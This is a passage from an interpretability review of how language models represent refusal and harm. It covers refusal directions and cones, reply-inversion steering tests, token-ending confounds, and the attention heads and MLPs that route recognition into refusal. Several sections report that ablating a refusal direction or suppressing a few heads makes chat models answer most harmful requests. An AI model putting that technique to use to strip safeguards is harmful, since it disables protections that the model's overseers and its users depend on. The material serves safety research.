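| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

Llama-2's default system prompt instructs the model to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. With its default prompt, Llama-2 still gave few harmful answers after the direction was removed, so safe behaviour does not always require the direction. The prompt's wording does not fully explain the difference between the model families, because Qwen 7B and 14B still gave harmful answers to 75.5% and 78.0% of the requests when they received Llama-2's prompt.

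Removing the direction lowered scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than 1% on average. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

The claim that refusal "is mediated by a single direction" means that each model has a direction whose removal largely stops it from refusing harmful requests and whose addition makes it refuse harmless ones. It doesn't imply that only one such direction exists or that the direction represents harm. Arditi and colleagues describe the work as closer to an existence proof than to a study of the best way to extract a direction. The finding also extends beyond transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026)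 rotated a transformer's refusal direction into the activation space of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model without attention, where it still controlled refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that the refusal direction is not unique. They used gradients to adjust a random vector step by step, instead of averaging activations. Removing the resulting vector should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it should cause refusal.

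This search produced directions that control refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Removing them also reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 40% less, on average, than removing the original direction. Some of the original direction's side effects were therefore not necessary for controlling refusal.

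Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that work. If $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular directions, the cone they span contains every mixture

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero. In two dimensions this is a wedge between two arrows, and in three it is like the corner of a room extended outwards. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal.

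Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. A plausible reason is that larger models' activations also have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model compared with 1,536 in the smallest), which leaves more room for separate directions.

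A model with a five-dimensional cone need not have five ways of deciding to refuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever two numbers in its activations, $x$ and $y$, add up to more than 4. Harmful requests give (3, 3) and harmless ones give (1, 1). Setting either number to zero on a harmful request lowers the total to 3, so the model answers. Adding 3 to either number on a harmless request raises the total to 5, so the model refuses. The two directions are perpendicular, and both control refusal, as does every direction between them, even though the model has only one rule.

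Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions can interact. When they removed the difference-in-means direction, the model's activations in later layers aligned less with a perpendicular refusal direction, and the reverse was also true. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this criterion, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last.

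Removing several of these independent directions at once from Gemma 2 2B produced more harmful answers than removing one, and removing four or more produced more than removing the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of multiple mechanisms, but it would also fit several separate signals that feed into one decision, like $x$ and $y$ above. The training method makes it harder to tell which explanation is right, because every direction was optimised towards the same target answers, which came from adding or removing the difference-in-means direction.

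A single direction may still be enough to control refusal in practice. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared interventions on one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One dimension gave nearly as much control over refusals of harmful requests as more dimensions did. They extracted directions in three ways, and distinct directions gave similar control, although one method worked poorly on Llama. This is compatible with the cones, since one direction can be enough even if there are many to choose from.

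### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Seven kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crime. The other four concern requests that omit necessary information, cannot be answered, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as human, for example by asking about its childhood.

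The directions clearly differ. In Gemma-2-9B, the hate-speech and crime directions had a cosine of 0.92, but many pairs had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind nearly always had cosines above 0.95.

Steering along any of them nevertheless increased refusal of harmful and harmless prompts together. The table shows the ranges for Gemma.

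| Steering strength | Four non-safety directions: harmful / harmless refused | Seven safety directions: harmful / harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–95% / 20–24% | 93–97% / 21–29% |
| 30 | 91–96% / 38–40% | 95–99% / 56–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% / 47–71% | 99–100% / 96–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% / 88–97% | 100% / 98–100% |

At equal strength, the safety directions cause more over-refusal. But the non-safety directions at strength 60 give roughly the same results as the safety directions at 30, so both seem to offer much the same trade-off. Joad and colleagues built the test set so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group. Steering towards refusal should not lower that rate, yet over-refusal is only 20–29% at the weakest strength, so the labels for steered and unsteered answers may not be fully comparable.

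The results were very different when Joad and colleagues removed each direction and counted how many previously refused prompts the model now answered. In Gemma, removing any single direction led the model to answer at most 14% of them. Depending on the direction, the figure ranged from 14% to 39% in Llama-3-8B and from 1% to 74% in Qwen-7B. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal raised it to 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama-3-8B and 87% in Qwen-7B. These single directions are much less effective than those of Arditi and colleagues, probably in part because the test included refusals unrelated to safety and the directions came from a fixed layer instead of a search for the most effective one.

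Simple geometry can explain why steering transfers between kinds of refusal more easily than removal. Suppose refusal depends on a direction $u$, and a researcher intervenes along another direction $r$ whose cosine with $u$ is $c$. Adding $r$ with strength $\alpha$ moves the activation along $u$ by $\alpha c$. Removing $r$ from an activation that lies a distance $s$ along $u$ leaves

$$s(1 - c^2).$$

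If $c$ is 0.5, doubling the dose makes up for the mismatch when a direction is added, but removing the direction leaves 75% of the signal in place. The four non-safety directions had cosines of 0.40 to 0.57 with the crime direction, which fits the roughly double dose they needed. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the direction a model uses, since any direction that partly overlaps with it will work at a high enough dose.

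Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for what the directions share. For each kind of refusal, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 SAE features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of the three layers studied, about 880 features appeared in all eleven lists. Joad and colleagues describe these as a shared core, with a tail of more specialised features for styles such as legal disclaimers or a short "I don't understand". The core may be smaller than this suggests, because ten of the eleven comparisons drew their harmless prompts from the same pool. Steering provides better evidence that refusal features play a causal role. Directions built from ten of these features reproduced the push towards refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect.

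The choice of direction most clearly affected the reasons a model gave for refusing. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused. When they used the direction for requests that treat the model as human, every refusal cited the model's own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear, and with the hate-speech direction, 72% cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced safety refusals.

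### Why control does not show recognition

A direction can control refusal without representing harm. Removing the original direction makes a model answer harmful prompts, but this does not show that the direction is how the model represents danger, or that removing it stops the model from detecting harm.

Suppose a model computes a harm signal $H$, sets a decision signal $D$ to 1 when $H$ is high, and writes a refusal whenever $D$ is 1. Setting $D$ to 0 makes the model answer every harmful request, and setting it to 1 makes the model refuse every harmless one, so $D$ passes the tests for being necessary and sufficient for refusal. But neither change affects $H$, so a model with $D$ removed would still detect harm as well as before.

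A difference in means cannot separate $H$ from $D$ if the model refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones. The 2024 study came close to this because its models refused nearly all harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues also filtered their validation and test sets to exclude harmful prompts that a model was likely to answer and harmless ones it was likely to refuse. They acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does, and that it could represent harm, danger or something with no simple description.

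The yoga refusal, which described yoga as potentially harmful, is weak evidence that the refusal direction represents danger. A model pushed into refusing has to continue with some reason, and refusals in its training data often mention danger. Joad and colleagues' results show that the stated reason reveals little about what the model has detected. When they asked how to steal money from an old lady and steered the model towards refusals of incomplete requests, the reply was that it did not understand and needed more context.

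Refusals unrelated to harm provide a more direct test. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. For example, a request for contact details might name a fictional person, whose details the model cannot know, or a real person, whose privacy it should protect. Each of these requests had a nearly identical counterpart that the model could answer. They subtracted the activations for the counterparts to get one direction for each type of refusal.

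In three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three further-trained versions of them, the cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. Son and colleagues found that the shared part, if passed straight to the output, would make words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. Differences between the grounds for refusal, such as legality or uncertainty, became prominent mainly in the last layers. They conclude that a model commits to refusing before it specifies why.

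If this is right, much of what controls a safety refusal is also present when the model declines a question about someone who does not exist, so this shared part cannot represent danger. But the overlap is incomplete. A probe trained on knowledge refusals separated safety refusals from their matched controls with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

Other results also suggest that the original safety direction does not simply encode a decision to refuse. Wang, Miehling and colleagues instructed models to refuse every request, including harmless ones about topics such as nuclear fusion. Removing the safety direction had little effect on these refusals, although it should have stopped them if the direction carried a general decision to refuse. They also tried to capture instructed refusal directly, but even five dimensions did not control it reliably. That failure is harder to interpret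 because they took these directions from the ends of completed answers rather than from the point where the model begins to respond.

Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused with harmless prompts it answered, so the decision differed but the harmfulness of the request did not. This gave a direction nearly perpendicular to the usual refusal direction (cosine about 0.10), although the two should be similar if the usual direction carries only the decision. Comparing refused with answered harmful prompts gave a direction closer to the usual one (cosine about 0.47). The usual direction therefore seems to mix the decision with something specific to harmful requests, though wrongly refused prompts are unusual and gave a less stable direction than the other comparisons.

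Adding or removing the refusal direction cannot show how much of it represents recognising harm and how much represents deciding to refuse. That requires measuring harm and refusal separately, using prompts where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) made such measurements in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and found a cosine of only 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction further downstream.

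## Harm recognition and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, focused on harmful prompts that chat models accept and harmless prompts that they refuse. They concluded that the models represent harm at the end of the user's instruction and refusal a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template. Later studies have reproduced only part of this, and one found that the harm measurement can depend almost entirely on which token ends the instruction.

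### Two places to read the same prompt

Zhao and colleagues first observed that models refused harmful instructions much less often without the chat-template control tokens that normally follow the instruction. The user's words had not changed, so the models still had all the information they needed to recognise the harm. Refusal seemed to depend on something that happens at the control tokens.

Zhao and colleagues compared the activation at the last token of the instruction with the activation at the last control token. The user adds nothing between these two tokens, so any difference in what the activations represent must come from the model's processing or from the tokens themselves.

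### Four groups of prompts

They sorted plain instructions, with no jailbreak wording, into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, harmful ones that it answered, and harmless ones that it refused. Prompts on which the model behaved as intended cannot separate harm from refusal, but they can serve as reference points. If $\mu_{\text{RH}}$ is the average activation for refused harmful prompts and $\mu_{\text{AH}}$ the average for answered harmless ones, the score

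$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{AH}})$$

is higher the closer a new activation $h$ lies to the refused harmful prompts. The useful evidence comes from scoring the prompts on which the model misbehaved.

| Prompts | If activations follow harm | If activations follow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | close to refused harmful prompts | close to answered harmless prompts |
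| Harmless but refused | close to answered harmless prompts | close to refused harmful prompts |

Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the instruction, the model's representation of a harmful instruction was close to those of other harmful instructions, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the template, the representation of that same instruction was instead close to those of harmless instructions that the model also answered.

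They repeated the analysis at neighbouring positions, which in Llama-2 were the last three tokens of the instruction and every control token after it. Averaged over the middle layers, the last token of the instruction was the only position where both misbehaving groups clustered by harmfulness, and this held in every model. It is slightly odd that a signal for something as general as harm should be so local, since one token earlier the model has usually read nearly everything that makes a request harmful.

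Zhao and colleagues point out that the clustering also has another possible explanation. The model may answer some harmful prompts because, by the end of the template, it has mistaken them for harmless ones. The activations there would then still represent harm, but incorrectly, and they would match the model's behaviour because the mistake caused it. The researchers had to intervene on the model to rule this out.

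### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction from the activations at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from those at the end of the template. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama-2 and Llama-3 refuse them. The refusals alone don't show whether the added direction made the model treat the request as harmful or triggered refusal directly.

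The reply-inversion test separates these possibilities by changing what the model should say when it recognises harm. Instead of asking for a cake recipe, the prompt states that a user wants to make a cake and asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm now calls for a word that would normally open a helpful answer, while "No" is closer to the language of refusal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

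| Request | Unsteered answer | After steering along the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

For the cake request, adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction left it at "No", which by itself could mean that the intervention had no effect. The bomb request is more informative because its answer was already "Certainly", and adding a direction that represented harm should have left it there. Adding the refusal direction changed it to "No", so that direction must represent something other than harm.

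The argument does not depend on what either direction is called. If both directions raised a single internal quantity that made refusal more likely, they would push the answer to the harm question the same way. They push it in opposite ways, so at least two quantities are needed to explain the results.

A simple model with two quantities reproduces the results. Let $H$ be the strength of the harm signal and $R$ the strength of the push towards refusal words, and let each unit of $H$ add $k$ units to $R$. An ordinary request leads to refusal when $R$ is high. In the reply-inversion test, let the preference for "Certainly" over "No" be

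$$aH - bR.$$

Adding $\alpha$ to $H$ raises $R$ by $k\alpha$, which makes refusal of an ordinary request more likely, and changes the preference for "Certainly" on the harm question by $\alpha(a - bk)$. Adding $\beta$ directly to $R$ also makes refusal more likely but changes the preference by $-b\beta$. If $a$ is larger than $bk$, the two interventions have opposite effects on the harm question, even though both make refusal of ordinary requests more likely. The harm signal can therefore be a cause of refusal and still be separate from the refusal signal.

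The test also shows that the harm direction does more than promote agreeable words such as "Certainly", since the same direction makes models refuse ordinary requests. But the direction could represent a broader concept than harm, because a direction for illegal or alarming subjects might also make a model answer that a request could cause harm.

It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, because a model that refuses declines to answer at all. Its authors replied that they use "refusal" as a functional label, and that the direction seems to produce words that express refusal, with the exact word depending on the context. They said that without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", the model sometimes ignores the harm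 question and declines, and sometimes answers with something like "No".

This fits the finding by Son and colleagues that the part shared by safety refusals and knowledge refusals favours words such as "sorry" over words such as "yes". It also means the test supports a weaker claim about refusal than about harm. The harm direction changes the answer to a question about harm, but the refusal direction makes negative replies more likely, which may not reflect a decision to decline.

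### Harm directions differ more between risks

Zhao and colleagues also compared directions for separate categories of risk. The harm directions varied more across categories than the refusal directions did. One would expect this if a model recognises fraud and violence by partly different signs but declines both in much the same way.

*Harmfulness directions in Olmo* gives some independent evidence that harm directions vary. It analysed Olmo 3 7B at 39 checkpoints saved across its training. Directions for different subcategories of harm occupied a shared, structured space but did not converge on a single direction.

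Refusal is only relatively consistent. Joad and colleagues computed eleven refusal directions. The directions for hate speech and crime were about as similar as Zhao and colleagues' account would lead us to expect, but many other pairs were much less similar.

If the asymmetry holds, a harm direction built from examples of one risk may miss another. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the asymmetry could help explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe requests on one subject makes it behave badly on others. Such training may act mainly on a refusal signal that all subjects share, rather than on the more specific harm signals. They did not test this explanation.

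### The angle depends on where researchers measure

In Llama-2, the cosine between the harm-recognition and refusal directions was about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reported a typical cosine of 0.012 between unrelated directions in OLMo-3-7B, so 0.1 indicates a weak overlap rather than none. A low cosine between directions from different tokens is also poor evidence that they represent different concepts, because a model may represent one concept differently at each token.

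In the same study, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B varied greatly with how the directions were constructed, and none of the values is the true measure of the angle between them. The cosine of 0.16 came from directions taken at two different positions. When both were taken at the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.977, but those directions came from overlapping sets of prompts and could hardly have differed. In the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, the cosine was 0.49.

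The angle between the harm and refusal directions also changes with depth. *HARC* computed both directions from 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, using the same two token positions as Zhao and colleagues. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar between layers 20 and 28. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. A refusal direction from the middle of the network may therefore carry much more harm information than one from a later layer.

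*HARC*, which goes on to train the two directions to activate together, also partly addresses the problem of comparing different tokens. It extracted a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. The harm direction came from comparing harmful replies with benign ones, and the refusal direction from comparing refusals with harmful replies to the same kind of prompt. At layer 27, the harm directions from prompts and replies were similar, as were the two refusal directions, while harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular both within and across prompts and replies. Position alone therefore does not explain the separation between harm and refusal. At layer 12, however, all four directions lay close to a single axis. *HARC* reports the same four-direction structure in five model families.

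Another way to remove the effect of position is to take both directions from the same token. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* did this for refusal and moral judgement, which is related to recognising harm but broader. At the control token just before the answer, the cosine between the two directions was 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B, 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. Activations at that token vary along only a handful of effective dimensions, and random directions matched to this variation regularly reach cosines of about 0.4. Unrelated directions would give values similar to those for OLMo and Llama, so these low values are better evidence of no detectable connection than of the active separation the paper infers.

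### Reruns of the steering test

The angles between directions provide little evidence either way, so the case for separate signals depends on steering. In 2026, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* repeated the reply-inversion test on two models that Zhao and colleagues had not featured. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B.

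*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* added a matched random control, and the result for Llama disappeared. The harm direction then flipped no replies and moved the answers slightly the wrong way, towards calling requests safe. The original 23% may have reflected the size of the push rather than its direction.

The study therefore bases its causal claim on Qwen, although about two thirds of Qwen's replies did not change. The harm direction may capture only part of what the model uses to answer the question, or the intervention may have been too weak for many prompts. An earlier attempt in the same line of work found no effect, which the study attributes to an intervention of the wrong magnitude.

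*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested whether models still recognise harm without refusal by removing the refusal direction from three models and measuring their accuracy on 48 forced-choice questions about moral judgement.

| Model | Harmful requests refused: before → after | Judgement accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81% |
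| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60% |

In OLMo and Qwen, the removal eliminated refusals and changed accuracy no more than removing random directions did, as would be expected if refusal were a separate signal downstream of recognition. Llama gave seven fewer correct answers out of 48, whereas removing random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 75%. The removal was also less effective at stopping refusals in Llama than in the other two models.

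The study attributes Llama's loss to a refusal decision that forms early and draws on broad moral content. *HARC*'s results suggest that removing the direction could also have removed some harm information, because the direction came from layer 13, close to where *HARC* found harm and refusal most alike in the same model. Both explanations could be true, and both imply that harm and refusal are less cleanly separated in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

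Fine-tuning provides similar evidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the harm reading at the end of the instruction barely changed. They used that reading to build Latent Guard, a detector of unsafe prompts. The reading's stability is reassuring only if it actually measures harm.

### The token that ends the instruction

In October 2026, it became much less certain whether harm recognition is a separate signal from refusal. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied billion-parameter base models from 75 separate pretraining runs, three on each of 25 mixtures of training data. Every model then received the same safety training. In 71 of the 75 runs, the token that ended the instruction explained nearly all the variation in readings along the harm direction.

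They measured this with eta squared, the share of the total variation that lies between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the group averages}}{\text{total variation}}.$$

Here, each group consists of prompts that end in the same token. Eta squared would be 0 if the last token did not help predict the reading, and 1 if it predicted the reading perfectly. It was between 0.97 and 0.99 in the 71 runs.

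The residual stream at each token starts from that token's embedding, so the activation at a full stop differs from the activation at a question mark or at the word "bomb", whatever the rest of the prompt contains. If harmful prompts tend to end differently from harmless ones, the difference between their mean final-token activations will include the difference between those endings.

Such a direction can fail to detect harm reliably and still work for steering. Suppose harm adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation, and a final full stop adds 3 to the second. All the harmful training prompts end in a full stop, and all the harmless ones in a question mark. The average activation is (1, 3) for the harmful prompts and (0, 0) for the harmless ones, so the "harm direction", which is the difference between them, is (1, 3). The table shows the results of applying this direction to new prompts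 without normalising it.

| New prompt | Activation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, full stop | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Harmless, full stop | (0, 3) | 9 |
| Harmful, question mark | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Harmless, question mark | (0, 0) | 0 |

Punctuation explains almost all the variance in the reading (eta squared is 81/82, or about 0.99), and a harmless statement scores far higher than a harmful question. Yet adding the direction to the harmless question moves its activation to (1, 3), which gives it the same first coordinate as a harmful prompt. If later layers use that coordinate to detect harm, steering will work as Zhao and colleagues reported.

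The confound therefore weakens some of their evidence more than the rest, especially the clustering at the last token of the instruction. If the harmful prompts that a model answered came from the same collections as those it refused, the two groups may have shared their endings as well as their harmfulness. Shared endings would also explain why the pattern appeared at that token and at none of its neighbours, which is hard to explain if the signal is simply harm. However, a harm signal that forms only when the instruction is complete could produce the same result, so the pattern's location does not prove that the endings were responsible.

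The comparison between risk categories has a similar weakness. If prompts about fraud tend to end differently from prompts about violence, their harm directions will differ for that reason alone. The refusal directions would seem more consistent simply because researchers measure them at a control token that is the same in every prompt.

For the same reason, the clustering at the end of the template is much safer evidence. The last control token never varies, so its identity cannot separate any prompts, although attention could still carry forward some information about the ending. In 10 of the 12 small models that Chang and colleagues tested, removing a refusal direction at least doubled the share of jailbreak prompts that the model did not refuse, even though the harm readings in nearly all the pretraining runs tracked the ending.

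The reply-inversion results also largely hold up. A direction that encoded only punctuation should not make a model call a cake recipe harmful or stop it from calling a bomb harmful, so some part of the direction must affect how later layers judge the request. The Qwen rerun is even less vulnerable to a punctuation effect because *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* built its harm direction from closely matched pairs of requests. One of its illustrative pairs contrasts embezzling an employer's funds with handling them honestly. Both requests end in a full stop, and matched endings cannot produce a difference in means.

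Chang and colleagues' result comes from models with a billion parameters, and larger models may have a stronger harm signal relative to the trace of the last token. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction from matched pairs separated harmful from harmless requests with a $d'$ of 5.01, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.9998 if the scores are normally distributed. This separation is hard to attribute to endings if both requests in each pair end the same way. The models in Zhao and colleagues' study and in *HARC* still need their own checks, and training on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts is likely to confuse harm with differences in how the prompts end.

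One check is to use only prompts with the same final token. Another is to subtract from each activation the average for all prompts that end in the same token, provided that both harmful and harmless prompts have that ending. Researchers can also test the direction on a model with random weights, where any separation between harmful and harmless prompts cannot come from their meaning. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* did this and found that some harm directions separated the prompts even before any training.

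## How recognition is turned into refusal

A chat model that recognises a request as harmful still has to generate a refusal. Researchers have tried to trace this step through the network, component by component.

Many of these studies work with attention heads. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head draws information from earlier tokens in its own pattern. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads. Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream, so researchers can remove or swap one head and leave the others alone.

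### A gate head and its amplifiers

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched for attention heads that connect recognition to refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The main tests used 120 pairs per model, each made up of a sensitive prompt and a matched control. These tests covered refusals of harmful requests, mainly in Phi and Gemma, and refusals on topics censored in China, mainly in Qwen.

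In Qwen, the signal for sensitive content forms around layers 15 and 16. A head in layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, then attends to the sensitive words. On a control prompt with the same syntax, it attends to punctuation instead. Later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, strengthen the push towards refusal, most clearly in layers 22 and 23. They attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they probably respond more to the output of earlier components than to the sensitive words.

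Looking for the heads that most directly promote refusal words would miss the gate, which ranked only 292nd in Qwen. Frank identified it by interchange. For each pair, the model first writes a short answer to the control prompt. Let $\ell(p)$ be the average negative log-probability of that answer's tokens after prompt $p$, which is higher the less likely the answer is. The answer is less likely after the sensitive prompt $s$ than after the control $c$. Frank then replaced one head's activation with its activation from the other prompt and calculated how much of this gap the swap accounts for:

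$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s \text{ with head from } c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c \text{ with head from } s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}.$$

If the gap is 2 and the first swap lowers $\ell(s)$ by 0.1, the head's necessity is 5%. These necessity and sufficiency scores measure a change in probabilities, unlike the tests of the same names, which count refusals. The last column of the table counts the later heads that contributed less to refusal after Frank removed the gate.

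| Model | Gate head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | layer 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | layer 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | layer 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. In Qwen, none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data matched the head's combined score. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths, so the gate does influence them. However, at least 90% of the difference between sensitive and control prompts reaches the output without the gate, even in Gemma. Frank ran the interchange test on only ten of Qwen's heads, so one of the others could have a larger effect.

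In each of the three models, one of the later heads tested pushed harder towards refusal after the gate was removed. This could mean that other components partly compensate for its loss.

Frank screened nine more models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found candidate heads with necessity scores of 1.0% to 4.7%, but did not check whether later heads depended on them. In all four comparisons of a smaller and a larger model from the same generation, the strongest single head had less effect in the larger one. If this holds more widely, single heads will have even less effect in the largest models.

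### Removing heads and counting refusals

In Frank's first test with 30 harmful prompts, removing heads did not eliminate refusal in either model. Phi refused all 30 prompts both before any intervention and after Frank removed the gate head. Removing a group of heads in the same layer left 28 refusals, and removing 26 heads across several layers left 18. In Gemma, even the largest intervention left 29 of 30.

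Frank then had human raters, who did not know which intervention they were judging, score 33 answers from Phi per condition.

| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate head | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| 26 heads across several layers | 14 |

It is unclear why removing ten heads had more effect than removing 26. The larger group may have included heads that push against refusal, which Frank found elsewhere in the study. None of the conditions removed ten random heads, so some of the lost refusals may come from general disturbance. But removing five or seven heads from one layer had only a small effect, which suggests that disturbance is not the whole explanation.

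A head can affect a model's internal refusal signal without changing whether the model refuses, if refusal depends on the combined contribution of many heads. Suppose ten heads each add 2 to the signal, and the model refuses whenever the signal is above 10. Removing one head lowers the signal from 20 to 18, which an internal measurement would detect, but the model still refuses. Removing five lowers it to 10, and the model stops refusing.

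Backup components are another possible reason. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied a well-understood circuit that completes sentences with the right name in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Three attention heads normally produce most of this behaviour, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads that take over when those three are removed. Something similar seems to happen with refusal. According to *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), previously dormant features became active as the experiments in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) removed refusal-related SAE features one after another.

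In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found that suppressing a few early attention heads made Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B answer nearly all the harmful requests in their test. Other heads in the middle layers were an important source of the harm signal in those layers. Refusal in these two models therefore depends on more than one head, but possibly on only a small fraction of each model's heads.

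Another problem with the Qwen results is that the model refused only 9 of 120 politically sensitive prompts outright, so for most of these prompts the measured difference can't be between refusing and answering. Qwen's gate may influence evasive or slanted answers as much as refusals.

### Attention carries harm and MLPs write refusal

Weng and colleagues' finding that harm is easiest to read from what attention adds, especially in early layers, covers only the first half of the path. To find which components push towards refusal, Weng and colleagues took the residual stream $h$ at intermediate points and passed it through the model's output stage, as if the network ended there. If $z_w(h)$ is the score that the output stage gives to token $w$, then the evidence for refusal is

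$$E(h) = \log \sum_{w \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_w(h)} - \log \sum_{w \in \text{compliance}} e^{z_w(h)}.$$

A component's contribution to refusal is $E$ after its update minus $E$ before it. Weng and colleagues compared this contribution on harmful and harmless prompts, so a component that pushes equally towards refusal on every prompt scores zero.

In all 18 chat models, the MLPs together contributed more to refusal than attention did. Post-training increased the MLPs' contribution in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, but increased attention's in only 12. It also shifted the MLPs' contribution toward later layers. The final quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution before post-training and 64% after it. The measure may exaggerate how late the contribution occurs, because the output stage is built for the last layer's activations and may miss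 earlier contributions represented in a different form.

Weng and colleagues then tested whether the two halves are connected. At several middle layers, they took what attention added for a harmful prompt and inserted it into the run on a matched harmless prompt. In another run, they also reset some later MLP updates to their values from the original harmless run. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts each model refused without a reasoning stage.

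| Model | Unmodified | Attention from the harmful prompt | The same, with later MLP updates reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

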